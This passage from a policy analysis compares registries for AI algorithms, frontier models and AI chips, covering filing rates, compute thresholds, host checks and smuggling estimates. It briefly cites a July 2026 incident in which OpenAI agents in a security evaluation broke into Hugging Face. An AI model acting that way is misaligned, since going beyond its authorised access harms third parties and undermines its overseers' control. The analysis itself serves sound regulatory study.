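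App stores can check for a registration number in seconds, much as launch companies could check that satellites are registered. The Chinese case fits the prediction that companies file more reliably when they need proof of filing to do business. It doesn't prove the prediction, because China's regulator is also powerful in other ways and some local governments pay companies to register. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) per algorithm.

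Such subsidies could lead to too many entries, a problem that none of the treaty schemes has. A start-up might well register an algorithm that hardly anyone uses if the city pays for it. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of registrants had filed only one algorithm, which they interpret as a sign of a diverse industry with many small companies. That seems mostly right, but the published entries don't include the user numbers needed to tell how many of these services matter.

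Nobody outside the government can tell what share of the services required to register have done so, because the published count shows only how many filed and the rules define who must file by vague criteria such as a service's "capacity for social mobilization". Officials have dealt with this vagueness by applying the rules to nearly every public-facing AI service. This approach leaves fewer borderline cases than New York's definition, but it excludes models that companies use only internally.

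One entry can also cover a lot of technology, so the number of entries on the public list is not a count of models. DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two registrations by that November, and the first appeared seven months before that model's release. Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, so the regulator may know much more than the public list shows.

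As in the chemical scheme, the public sees only a summary of what the regulator receives. Companies submit a security self-assessment, with a different template for each kind of algorithm. Providers of large models also submit test questions, lists of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. The public sees little more than the algorithm's name, type, purpose and owner, in batches of Word documents that nobody can search together. Unlike the OPCW, China's regulator has no published inspection record that would show how accurate the filings are. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify so much material.

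### Britain's register of government algorithms

Some governments also keep registers of the AI they use themselves. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found 69 such public registers worldwide by 2024. Britain's register is a useful test because it began as voluntary and became compulsory.

The British register opened in November 2021 and held fewer than ten records in 2022. In February 2024 the government made filing compulsory for central departments and some other public bodies, but it set no penalty and no outside review. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* counts only two new records in 2024 before November. That month the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Guardian that the public sector hadn't taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough.

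Filing then picked up. The register had more than 70 records by May 2025 and 133 by the middle of 2026. In December 2024, around the time of Kyle's remark, the government published a policy that set out which organisations and tools had to be on the register, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Officials also worked with departments to find their tools, and offered other public bodies tailored help from July 2025.

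These steps came too close together to tell which one worked, but making filing compulsory evidently achieved little by itself. Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* attributes the slow start to the work of finding the tools. Arms reporting has the same bottleneck. Britain is a rich country with a large civil service, so the lack of an established routine again explains more than the lack of money.

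The UK government says it met its main target, which was to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools that departments had identified as of March 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* concludes that this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms, but the target was too narrow to support that conclusion. It covered only tools that departments had identified, so a department that searched carelessly had fewer records to publish and could meet the target sooner. It also left out the departments' associated public bodies and any tools that officials adopted after March 2025.

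### Checking registers against outside lists

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, provide a rough outside check. In mid-2026, they collected 8,368 records from government AI registers and international lists. They then looked for systems that appeared both in a country's own register and in Public Sector Tech Watch, an international list of government technology projects. They used a computer search to find possible matches and confirmed them by hand.

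| Country | Records in its own register | Records on the outside list | Outside records also in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 (74%) |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 (21%) |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 (5%) |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 (4%) |

Multiplying the lengths of the two British lists and dividing by the number of tools that appear on both, as in the method for estimating unreported arms deliveries, gives an estimate of about 3,000 tools. The true number for central government is probably far lower, because the outside list may include tools from councils and other bodies that don't have to file, and the researchers may have missed matches where the two lists used different names. But even a tenth of the estimate would be more than twice the number on the register.

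Norway's high figure needs caution too, because some entries on the outside list may have come from the Norwegian register. Das and Guha warn against treating either kind of list as the truth. The comparison gives stronger evidence that these registers are incomplete than of how much they leave out.

The Dutch register, which Pi and colleagues describe as voluntary, has eleven times as many records as Britain's compulsory one. This is probably partly because more kinds of public body file with it. The contrast still suggests that a legal duty matters less than one might expect. Similarly, the voluntary UN arms register receives about as many reports a year as the binding treaty.

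British entries have well over 99% of the available fields filled in. This supports the prediction that a register's own figures will look better than its coverage.

New York City has the same problem with its own agencies. Its annual report on their algorithmic tools listed a record number in March 2026. But a state audit that year found that the city lacked a complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Because the city doesn't know how many tools are in use, it can't tell whether agencies are reporting a larger share of them.

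### Long forms and empty boxes

The US federal inventory of government AI uses is the largest register that Das and Guha studied, with 3,611 records. It is also the most ambitious, covering 21 of the 23 topics into which they grouped the registers' questions. It is the only one that covers how people can appeal against a decision. Only one other register covers risks, and only one other covers outside evaluation.

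Federal agencies fill in an average of 55% of the available fields on this form, the lowest rate of any register in the study. Argentina's agencies fill in 100%, but their form covers only five topics. Multiplying topics by completion rates gives about 11 or 12 answers in a typical American record and five in an Argentine one. The longer form yields more information despite its lower completion rate.

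Blanks like these are easier to spot than the vague entries in the satellite register, because readers and anyone enforcing the rules can see exactly what is missing. But a useless answer still raises the completion rate, so an agency under pressure to improve that rate could write something vague in every box.

Reporting is also uneven between agencies. Five supplied 58% of the American records, and NASA alone supplied 15%. NASA may use more AI than other agencies or may report it more diligently, and the inventory can't show which.

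## What the records predict for AI model registries

Large developers would probably file nearly everything that a national model registry required, yet the registry could still miss half of the models that officials want to know about. The main problem is scope, because the usual proposal requires developers to file only once a model passes a training-compute threshold and is publicly released. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases with less compute than the usual threshold, and by December it had three newer, unreleased models. Better enforcement can't close this gap, but officials could close much more of it by covering companies instead of individual models and requiring them to file once a model is in internal use.

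### Two designs for a national registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) urged governments to find out who was training the most capable models. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield (2024), worked out the idea in detail in *AI Model Registries*.

| | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
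| Who files | Developers of models slightly above GPT-4's level | Developers of models that pass any of several thresholds |
| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public release, with updates twice a year |
| What they disclose | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Size, training compute and data, broad architecture, hardware, security, test results, uses, monitoring |
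| Who can read it | The government | The government, though anyone can check whether a model is registered |
| Enforcement | Ban on deploying or using unregistered models, removal from the registry for deceptive filings | Customers must check registration, fines as a share of turnover |

Both designs have developers file before release, while they still need something from the registry, and both give customers a reason to ask for proof of filing. Judging by China's filing system, this should produce a high filing rate for models that companies sell.

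The forms look weaker. McKernon and colleagues want a plain description of what each model does, and they give "This model generates strings of text based on prompts" as an example of an acceptable answer. That describes almost every language model, so it is about as uninformative as the function code that the United States gives most of its satellites.

Hadfield and colleagues also argue that a registry would reveal which companies are trying to evade the rules. It would do so only if officials had another way to learn about unregistered models.

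Later proposals extend registration to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registering agents as well as frontier models. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Werbach in which companies get legal protections for registering an agent's function, data access and responsible owner. Rewarding registration could suit agents better than fining companies that don't register, because officials would struggle to find every small business that runs an agent. But rewards could also fill the registry with agents that hardly anyone uses, as China's subsidies may have done with algorithms.

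### Who files when three companies share a model

Suppose a company trains a model and publishes its weights. A start-up adapts the model to assess loan applications, and a cloud company runs the adapted version for the start-up's customers. The original developer may never hear of the adapted version, the start-up used very little compute to make it, and the cloud company only runs it. If a law mentions only "the developer", it is unclear which of the three should register the adapted version.

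The law should therefore name one filer for each step:

- The company that trained the original model files a full entry.
- The first company to offer an adapted version files a short entry that gives the original's registration number and describes the changes.
- The host files nothing, but keeps a record of the registration numbers of the models it runs.

A registry also needs a default rule for models from abroad, because a foreign developer may have no reason to file. The EU's chemicals register covers imports as well as domestic production, and a model registry could likewise make the company that brings a model to market responsible for registering it. That company may not know how much compute the foreign developer used, so the form should allow "unknown" as an answer rather than require a guess.

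China already separates these roles to some extent. Pi and colleagues describe one filing track for algorithms and another for large models. A fifth of the algorithm entries cover technical support for generative AI rather than the registrant's own service. Companies must also name the person responsible for the algorithm and prove that they employ them. This could prevent the lapses that occur when an official leaves and nobody takes over the filing, provided that companies have to name a replacement.

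### What counts as a new model

Developers were already changing their models' weights almost every week in early 2025, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that changed five models every week and registered each change would file 260 entries a year, and few officials would read them.

McKernon and colleagues propose grouping versions of a model into families, much as US regulators let a drug company register several doses of the same drug together. They point out that GPT-3 was originally eight models and that the name now covers at least fifty. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous highest figure by 20% for size, training compute, training data or score on a test of some dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name. After two years, new versions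 would have to go into a new family.

Companies would be tempted to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, every model in a family would have to meet the rules for the most capable one. If a developer added a small, harmless model to a family of powerful ones, the small model would face unnecessary security requirements.

The 20% rule has a loophole. If each version is compared with the strongest one so far, five successive increases of 15% would double the training compute (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) without requiring a full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would fix this, because the total increase would exceed 20% after the second step.

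A model can also improve greatly without growing, which is a harder problem. The two-year limit is supposed to deal with this, but developers now release several generations of models in that time. A jump in test scores would be a better trigger, although McKernon and colleagues warned in 2024 that reliable tests didn't exist yet.

California's law leaves each developer to define when it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York City's hiring law had a similar weakness, since employers decided for themselves whether it covered them. California's version is somewhat better because developers have to publish their definitions, but two companies could still treat the same change differently and both comply.

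Fixed reporting dates would help with models that change gradually. The EU's voluntary code of practice combines dates with events. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies that sign the code send a report by the time a model goes on the market and within five days of a confirmed update. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Using both dates and events seems best, with a very short form for the events. A registry that relied on the six-month date alone could miss a model for half a year, and relying only on events would make it depend on each company's judgment of which changes are important.

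### Training, internal use or release

McKernon and colleagues would start the duty to register at a model's public release. They argue that information about a model is less reliable before then, and that many models are never released. Release also exposes a model to far more people who might misuse it. They concede that a model could do harm earlier, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone stole its weights.

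Events in 2026 have made the case for starting registration at release much weaker. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart on which Anthropic plotted three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November. Both companies may release these models eventually, but until then a registry that starts at release would omit the most capable model Anthropic is known to have.

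California's law already requires developers to review their risk assessments before "extensive" internal use of a model as well as before release. "Extensive" is vague, and a registry would need a more precise starting point, such as the day a developer first lets staff outside the testing team use the model.

A developer could complete a single registry entry for each model in stages. It would give the planned training compute when training starts, add test results before internal use, and fill in the rest at release. The chemical scheme already collects forecasts, and the countries required to submit them nearly always do so on time. A developer that abandoned a model would only have to file one short form and a note that the project had ended.

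Unreleased models would still be the easiest to leave out of a registry, because they have no customers to ask for a registration number. Large developers would probably register most of them anyway, since many employees know the models exist. A military project or a company in serious legal trouble might not register its models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee their AI agents, with outside evaluators working inside the company. Officials could check the registry against these reports. If a developer reported using a large share of its compute for training but had registered no new model for a year, officials would know to ask why.

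### A threshold that misses the frontier

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, as did President Biden's executive order, and McKernon and colleagues use it in their example.

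The threshold may still cover the largest models, though it misses many of those trained with less compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

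Suppose a regulator wants to know about 20 models. Eight fall below the threshold, and three of the other 12 are never released. Developers must register the remaining nine, and they do. Legal compliance is then 100% (9 of 9), but coverage is 45% (9 of 20).

Now suppose that a lower threshold would catch six of the eight small models, all of which are on the market:

| Models that must be registered | Number | Coverage if every developer files |
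|---|---|---|
| Released, above the old threshold | 9 | 45% |
| Released or used internally, above the old threshold | 12 | 60% |
| Released, above the lower threshold | 15 | 75% |
| Released or used internally, above the lower threshold | 18 | 90% |

If developers had registered only six of the original nine, coverage would have been 30%. Perfect enforcement would add 15 percentage points, while the wider rules could add another 45. The last row is optimistic, because some developers would surely leave out internal models. Even if they left out all three, coverage would be 75%.

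Anthropic has suggested lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A registry that covered models only from release might also have missed the models involved if OpenAI had not released them.

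A lower compute threshold is worth having, but its benefit would be temporary. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, that decline would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include failed runs or compute used to generate artificial training data. Suppose the registration threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model takes 0.90 × 10²⁶ for initial training, 0.15 × 10²⁶ for later training and 0.10 × 10²⁶ to generate data. Its total is 0.90, 1.05 or 1.15 × 10²⁶, depending on what counts, so the developer may be able to choose whether it has to file. The satellite register's term "general function" was also vague, but vagueness about training compute affects whether a model is registered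 at all.

Other triggers could make up for some of this. McKernon and colleagues would also cover models that use at least 10¹² parameters at a time or are trained on at least 10¹⁴ units of text. A model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ units of training text needs only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but would qualify by size alone. Their widest trigger covers models trained with at least 10²³ operations that make cyberattacks or attacks with certain weapons easier to carry out. It would probably cover most leading models today, but it applies only if someone has demonstrated the danger, and developers do much of the testing.

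Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the rules on the developer, using a measure such as its total annual spending on AI research or compute. They count five to ten US companies that train frontier models. A rule based on the company would have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, one of their main examples. This small 2024 model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

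The treaty records suggest another advantage, which may be the most important. If a regulator knows which companies must file, it can see which have not, as the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat can with governments. It still can't tell how many models each company has, but it can require each company to confirm that its list is complete.

A company-based rule should supplement a compute threshold, not replace it, because it would miss a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on the scale of initial training become less effective as developers find other ways to improve their models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, defends compute as a workable proxy, but only if governments keep updating the definition and pay attention to capability. These positions are compatible. A registry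 can still use compute as a reason to ask a developer for an entry, but it should not assume that a model is unimportant because it was trained with little compute.

### Hosts that accept only registered models

Cloud companies, app stores and model-sharing sites could refuse models that have no registration number. There are far fewer of these businesses than users, and they are easier to fine. McKernon and colleagues would fine businesses that use unregistered models but think prosecuting individuals would waste public money. Developers would get a digital certificate to show customers, and anyone could look up a model in a public database.

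A host can tell whether a model has a registration number, but not whether it needs one, because developers usually keep their training compute secret. The host should require either the number or a signed statement that the model is exempt, and the registry should keep the statement. A developer that evaded registration would then have to sign a false statement.

The host's check has other limits:

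- A valid number doesn't prove that the model on the server is the one in the entry, since a developer could use an old number for a much stronger version.
- Once a site has published a model's weights, people can copy them and run them on their own computers, where no host will ask for a number.
- A company that runs an internal model in its own data centre is its own host.

So hosts would mainly improve filing for models on the market, where filing would probably be fairly good anyway. The EU could easily start with platforms such as Hugging Face. As *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains, developers who share general-purpose models there already have to document them, and the platform could add a box for a registration number to each model's page.

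### What to put on the form

Every company on the regulator's list should have to file a nil report when it has nothing to register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* cites research that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms, and nil reports would have shown which of them had none to register. A developer could confirm that its list is complete when it files its twice-yearly updates. The rolling nil reports on arms last three years, which would be far too long for AI.

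Required fields would improve entries only if the questions are specific. Instead of asking for a model's "intended use", the form could ask whether the developer lets it run code, operate other software without supervision or advise on medical treatment. Yes-or-no questions like these would prevent vague answers, though not false ones. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report the results of whatever tests they have run, without requiring any particular test. This keeps the burden low, but a company that runs few tests has less to report than a careful one. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, with "not tested" as a permitted answer, would show which abilities each company hadn't tested.

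Both of the main proposals keep nearly all of the registry confidential. That probably goes too far, because outsiders can find missing models only if they can read the list. A public page could give the model's name, its developer, the release date and the original model it came from, with compute, data and test results in a confidential annex. The public part should be compulsory, because some governments restrict a whole arms report when only a few figures are sensitive. Even an unreleased model's name could reveal a company's plans, so the registry could publish only the number of such models until their release.

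### Objections and replies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the cutoff at about a hundredth of what leading models use. Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published four days later, suggest that the difference is often much smaller, but the worry about small companies is still reasonable. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers, but it can afford the paperwork, so this doesn't answer Sacks's concern.

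It would be better to set different thresholds for different duties. Filing a short registry entry costs little compared with training a model, but an audit may be expensive. A government could require registration of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and require audits only of the largest companies.

The registry would also face administrative delays. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. The steps it lists for public notice and comment add up to 128 days. If changing a question took as long, the form would often be out of date, so Congress would be wise to exempt a model registry from part of this process.

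Trade secrets are a stronger objection. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing compute figures puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep them secret. Other developers may disagree, and details of training methods are worth much more than a compute total. A registry could ask for a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, as the chemical scheme does for its less dangerous chemicals. It could also leave out training methods, since officials can tell who is responsible for a model without them.

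Confidential filings could leak. McKernon and colleagues warn that data centre locations, the names of people with access to a model and the results of dangerous-capability tests could all help an attacker. They recommend strict security, but governments lose well-protected data too, so it would be safer to collect less. Neither proposal has developers hand over the models themselves. For sensitive tests, the registry could also record only that the test exists and who holds the results, so that officials can ask for them. An international registry would need even shorter entries, because many more people could read them.

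Finally, critics may fear, with some basis, that registration will turn into licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed licences for releasing frontier models, and potentially for developing them, as an option for governments. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" where the public wants licensing. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now but list it among the policies that a registry could later support.

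A registry could also become a licensing scheme by accident. If nobody may use an unregistered model, an office that can delay or cancel a registration can keep the model off the market. To prevent this, the law could require the office to issue a number automatically for every complete form and let only a court cancel it. The office would then rely mainly on fines, which is sensible anyway, because officials would hesitate to cancel the registration of a model that thousands of businesses use.

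A later government could still require a licence, but it wouldn't need a registry to do so. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026) reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic proposed a power to block models that threaten very serious harm. Legislators can debate such a power on its merits, and a registry of who has which models could give them evidence against licensing as well as for it.

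## What the records predict for compute registries

A register of AI chips would probably be more complete than a register of AI models, because few companies make the chips and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. It would be weakest on chips that owners resell or smuggle, which are the ones governments most want to find. Outside estimates of the world's stock could reveal that a register was missing a quarter of all chips, but they are too rough to reveal that it was missing only the smuggled ones, which are about 3% of the total. Finding smuggled chips would require serial numbers and visits to data centres, and rival governments might well refuse the visits.

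### Chips, data centres and training runs

Of the things a compute registry could list, chips are the most like satellites. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, and they all come from a few places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports fewer than two dozen plants making advanced chips as of 2023. The big difference is that a chip can move without outsiders noticing, while anyone with a telescope or radar can follow a satellite.

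Data centres are more like chemical plants, with a threshold in megawatts instead of tonnes. They don't move, and outsiders can estimate their size even in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research group's collection of estimates, puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But a data centre's capacity doesn't show what its owner uses it for.

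A training run is more like a model than like either of these. It ends after weeks or months and leaves behind only a file. A cloud company can see that a customer is using 20,000 chips, but may not know whether the customer is training a model or running one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that record how many operations it performs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses adapting them for regulators. Someone would still have to read the counters on thousands of chips and avoid counting the same work twice. For now, it makes more sense to have developers report their runs to a model registry and to use data-centre records as a check.

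### Proposals and bills

Several designs date from mid-2025, when researchers were working out how governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They disagreed about who should file:

- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their chips and the chips' locations, and update the entry at each sale. Data centres would register too, perhaps above 1 megawatt, which is enough for about 1,000 H100s. It rates both registers as feasible within a year.
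- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, from the factory until someone destroys the chip. Governments would share only limited, aggregated information about data centres.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add each chip's declared use to the record and send certified auditors to large sites. It offers Intelsat as a model for tracking ownership, which is an unfortunate choice, since some of Intelsat's own satellites are among those that no state registered.

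It would be best to require reports from both sellers and owners, because the register could then compare them.

*The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to locate existing chip stockpiles soon, because chips become harder to track as they spread to many small owners. It also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services. This would simplify a register but make small companies more dependent on a few large ones.

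In the United States, the closest thing to a chip register is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. That December, Congress left a different chip-export measure out of the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). This year, House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

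The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. A committee version from March 2026 gave the department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move the chips before the auditors arrive. Short notice matters more for chips than for chemicals, because owners could move a rack of servers within the five days' notice that inspectors give some chemical plants, but couldn't move a plant that quickly.

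Even if it passes, the act would create only a partial register, because it covers only chips sent abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the act could cover at most about 28% of that computing power. Registering exports is a sensible start for catching smugglers, but it would not help with checking what American companies do with their own chips.

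The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia staff privately saying that "of course" they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment on Foster's account.

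Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. On 30 November, it announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to use its location-checking software. It gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is probably around 1% of the world's AI chips. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

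An executive at a company that sells servers in Malaysia told Martin that the new American rules add compliance work for honest customers. He also said his company would gladly promise to use Nvidia's software if that helped customers get approval. Proof of filing could therefore be a strong incentive here, as it seems to be in China.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip changes hands several times, and each step has its own likely failure.

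| Step | Who could report | Who could confirm | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer, such as Nvidia | The factory that made the chip | Disputes over which chips count |
| Sale through a distributor | Server maker or distributor | Chip designer, customs, buyer | One total for several buyers |
| Installation | Data-centre owner | Seller, location software, inspectors | Stale entries after chips move |
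| Resale | Old owner and new owner | Each other | Nobody claims the chips |
| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Customer | One total for all customers |
| Disposal | Last owner | Recycler, or the maker if it takes chips back | Entries for chips that no longer exist |

**Distributors.** A distributor's report that it sold 5,000 chips to "various" customers is almost useless, as with Botswana's arms imports. A list of serial numbers for each buyer would solve this. The importing country can also check the seller. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). That is a lot of work for a customs service, and smaller countries would probably struggle to do it.

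Resale can cause registration problems, as it did when a buyer took over the New Skies satellites, which someone else had launched. A chip's seller may assume that the buyer will update the register, while the buyer assumes that the seller already has. The law could prevent this by keeping the seller as the registered owner by default, with all the duties that involves, until the buyer confirms the transfer. The seller would then have a good reason to press the buyer to confirm. The law should also specify who files when an owner goes bankrupt, since creditors may not know that the register exists.

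**Cloud customers.** Nvidia already collects some information about who rents computing power. It now demands neoclouds' customer lists before allocating them any chips, according to a report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have also needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Some customers rent by the hour, so a register of every rental would be out of date immediately. The register should probably list only large, long-term customers. It would have to add up each customer's rentals across cloud companies, because no single company can see the total.

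**Disposal.** Entries for discarded chips would probably go out of date, as satellite entries do, because owners have little reason to report disposal. A false report of destruction is also hard to disprove, as chemical inspectors found when they searched a scrapyard for Syria's missing cylinders. Makers could help by offering refunds for chips that no longer work, which would encourage owners to return them and let makers report the serial numbers.

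### Comparing sellers' and buyers' reports

Customs data already allow a rough version of the comparison between import and export reports that the UN arms register was designed for. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs services can classify or value the same server differently.

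The comparison was possible because only the sellers had much reason to hide the trade. Selling these chips breaks American export rules, but reselling them inside China is legal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If a registry punished Chinese buyers for declaring such chips, the buyers would have as much reason as the sellers to hide the trade, and the discrepancy could disappear from the records.

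Comparing reports doesn't reveal a sale that both sides conceal. But serial numbers let a chip register keep a running balance for each owner, which the arms register lacks. Suppose a distributor reports selling 400 chips to a data-centre company, and the company confirms it. The company later sells 150 of them, and neither it nor the buyer reports the sale. The register still lists the company as the owner of 400 chips, but an inspector will find only 250. Nuclear inspectors use similar accounts to check for missing material.

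A Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 may have been in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. Still, finding the discrepancy required a count on site as well as the sales records.

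The balance works only for chips that have entered the register. Owners of existing chips would have to file an opening declaration, much as governments did when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. An owner could leave chips out of that declaration. Makers' old sales records would show which large buyers had declared too few chips, but would be less helpful for chips that had already changed hands several times.

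### How good the independent total is

Estimates of chip stocks usually convert different chips into H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| What researchers estimated | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | About 20 million | One correction changed the total by about 5% |
| Computing power available to China, including rentals abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
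| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The world total comes from Epoch AI and appears in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also gives the estimate for China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates chip sales from financial reports and company disclosures, so the total depends on what chip companies report but not on any register. This reliance on the companies is only a limited problem, because a company that understated its sales to a regulator would also have to mislead its investors, and companies usually want to show investors high sales.

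In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its total by about 1 million H100 equivalents. If a register lists 18 million and the true total is between 19 and 21 million, the register covers between 86% and 95% of the total. Officials would then know that the register was fairly complete, which officials behind most registers of algorithms cannot say of theirs. But Epoch's 5% correction was larger than the estimated stock of smuggled chips, so comparing the register's total with Epoch's could not reveal whether those chips were missing from the register.

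Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. Epoch AI estimated 530,000 from evidence about chips leaving the legal market and 700,000 from evidence about resale in China. The two estimates are fairly close, but they rely partly on the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

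Electricity use provides a separate check on individual sites. At 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100s, a data centre that declares 5,000 of them but draws 50 megawatts has enough power for ten times as many. The owner may be using the rest for ordinary computing, so the gap justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove that any chips are undeclared. Worldwide power use is a poor guide to the total number of chips, because newer chips do more work per watt.

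Because ownership of AI computing power is concentrated, a register could get most of its coverage from five reliable filers, just as the arms register does from a few large exporters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The concern about small owners in *The Closing Window* still partly applies, because total computing power has grown so fast that the remaining 29% is almost certainly more chips than the 37% held by others in early 2024.

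### Commercial and military secrecy

Companies have some good reasons to object to a register. From the number of chips in a new data centre, a rival can infer how large a model the owner plans to train and when training could start. Competitors could use a cloud company's customer list to poach its customers. If the register leaked, saboteurs would have the data centres' addresses.

The largest owners' total computing power isn't very secret, since researchers already publish estimates of it. The sensitive information is mostly about individual sites and customers, and a register could keep it confidential, as the OPCW does with information about chemical plants. Giving customer lists to a public authority also seems safer than giving them to Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in who buys computing power.

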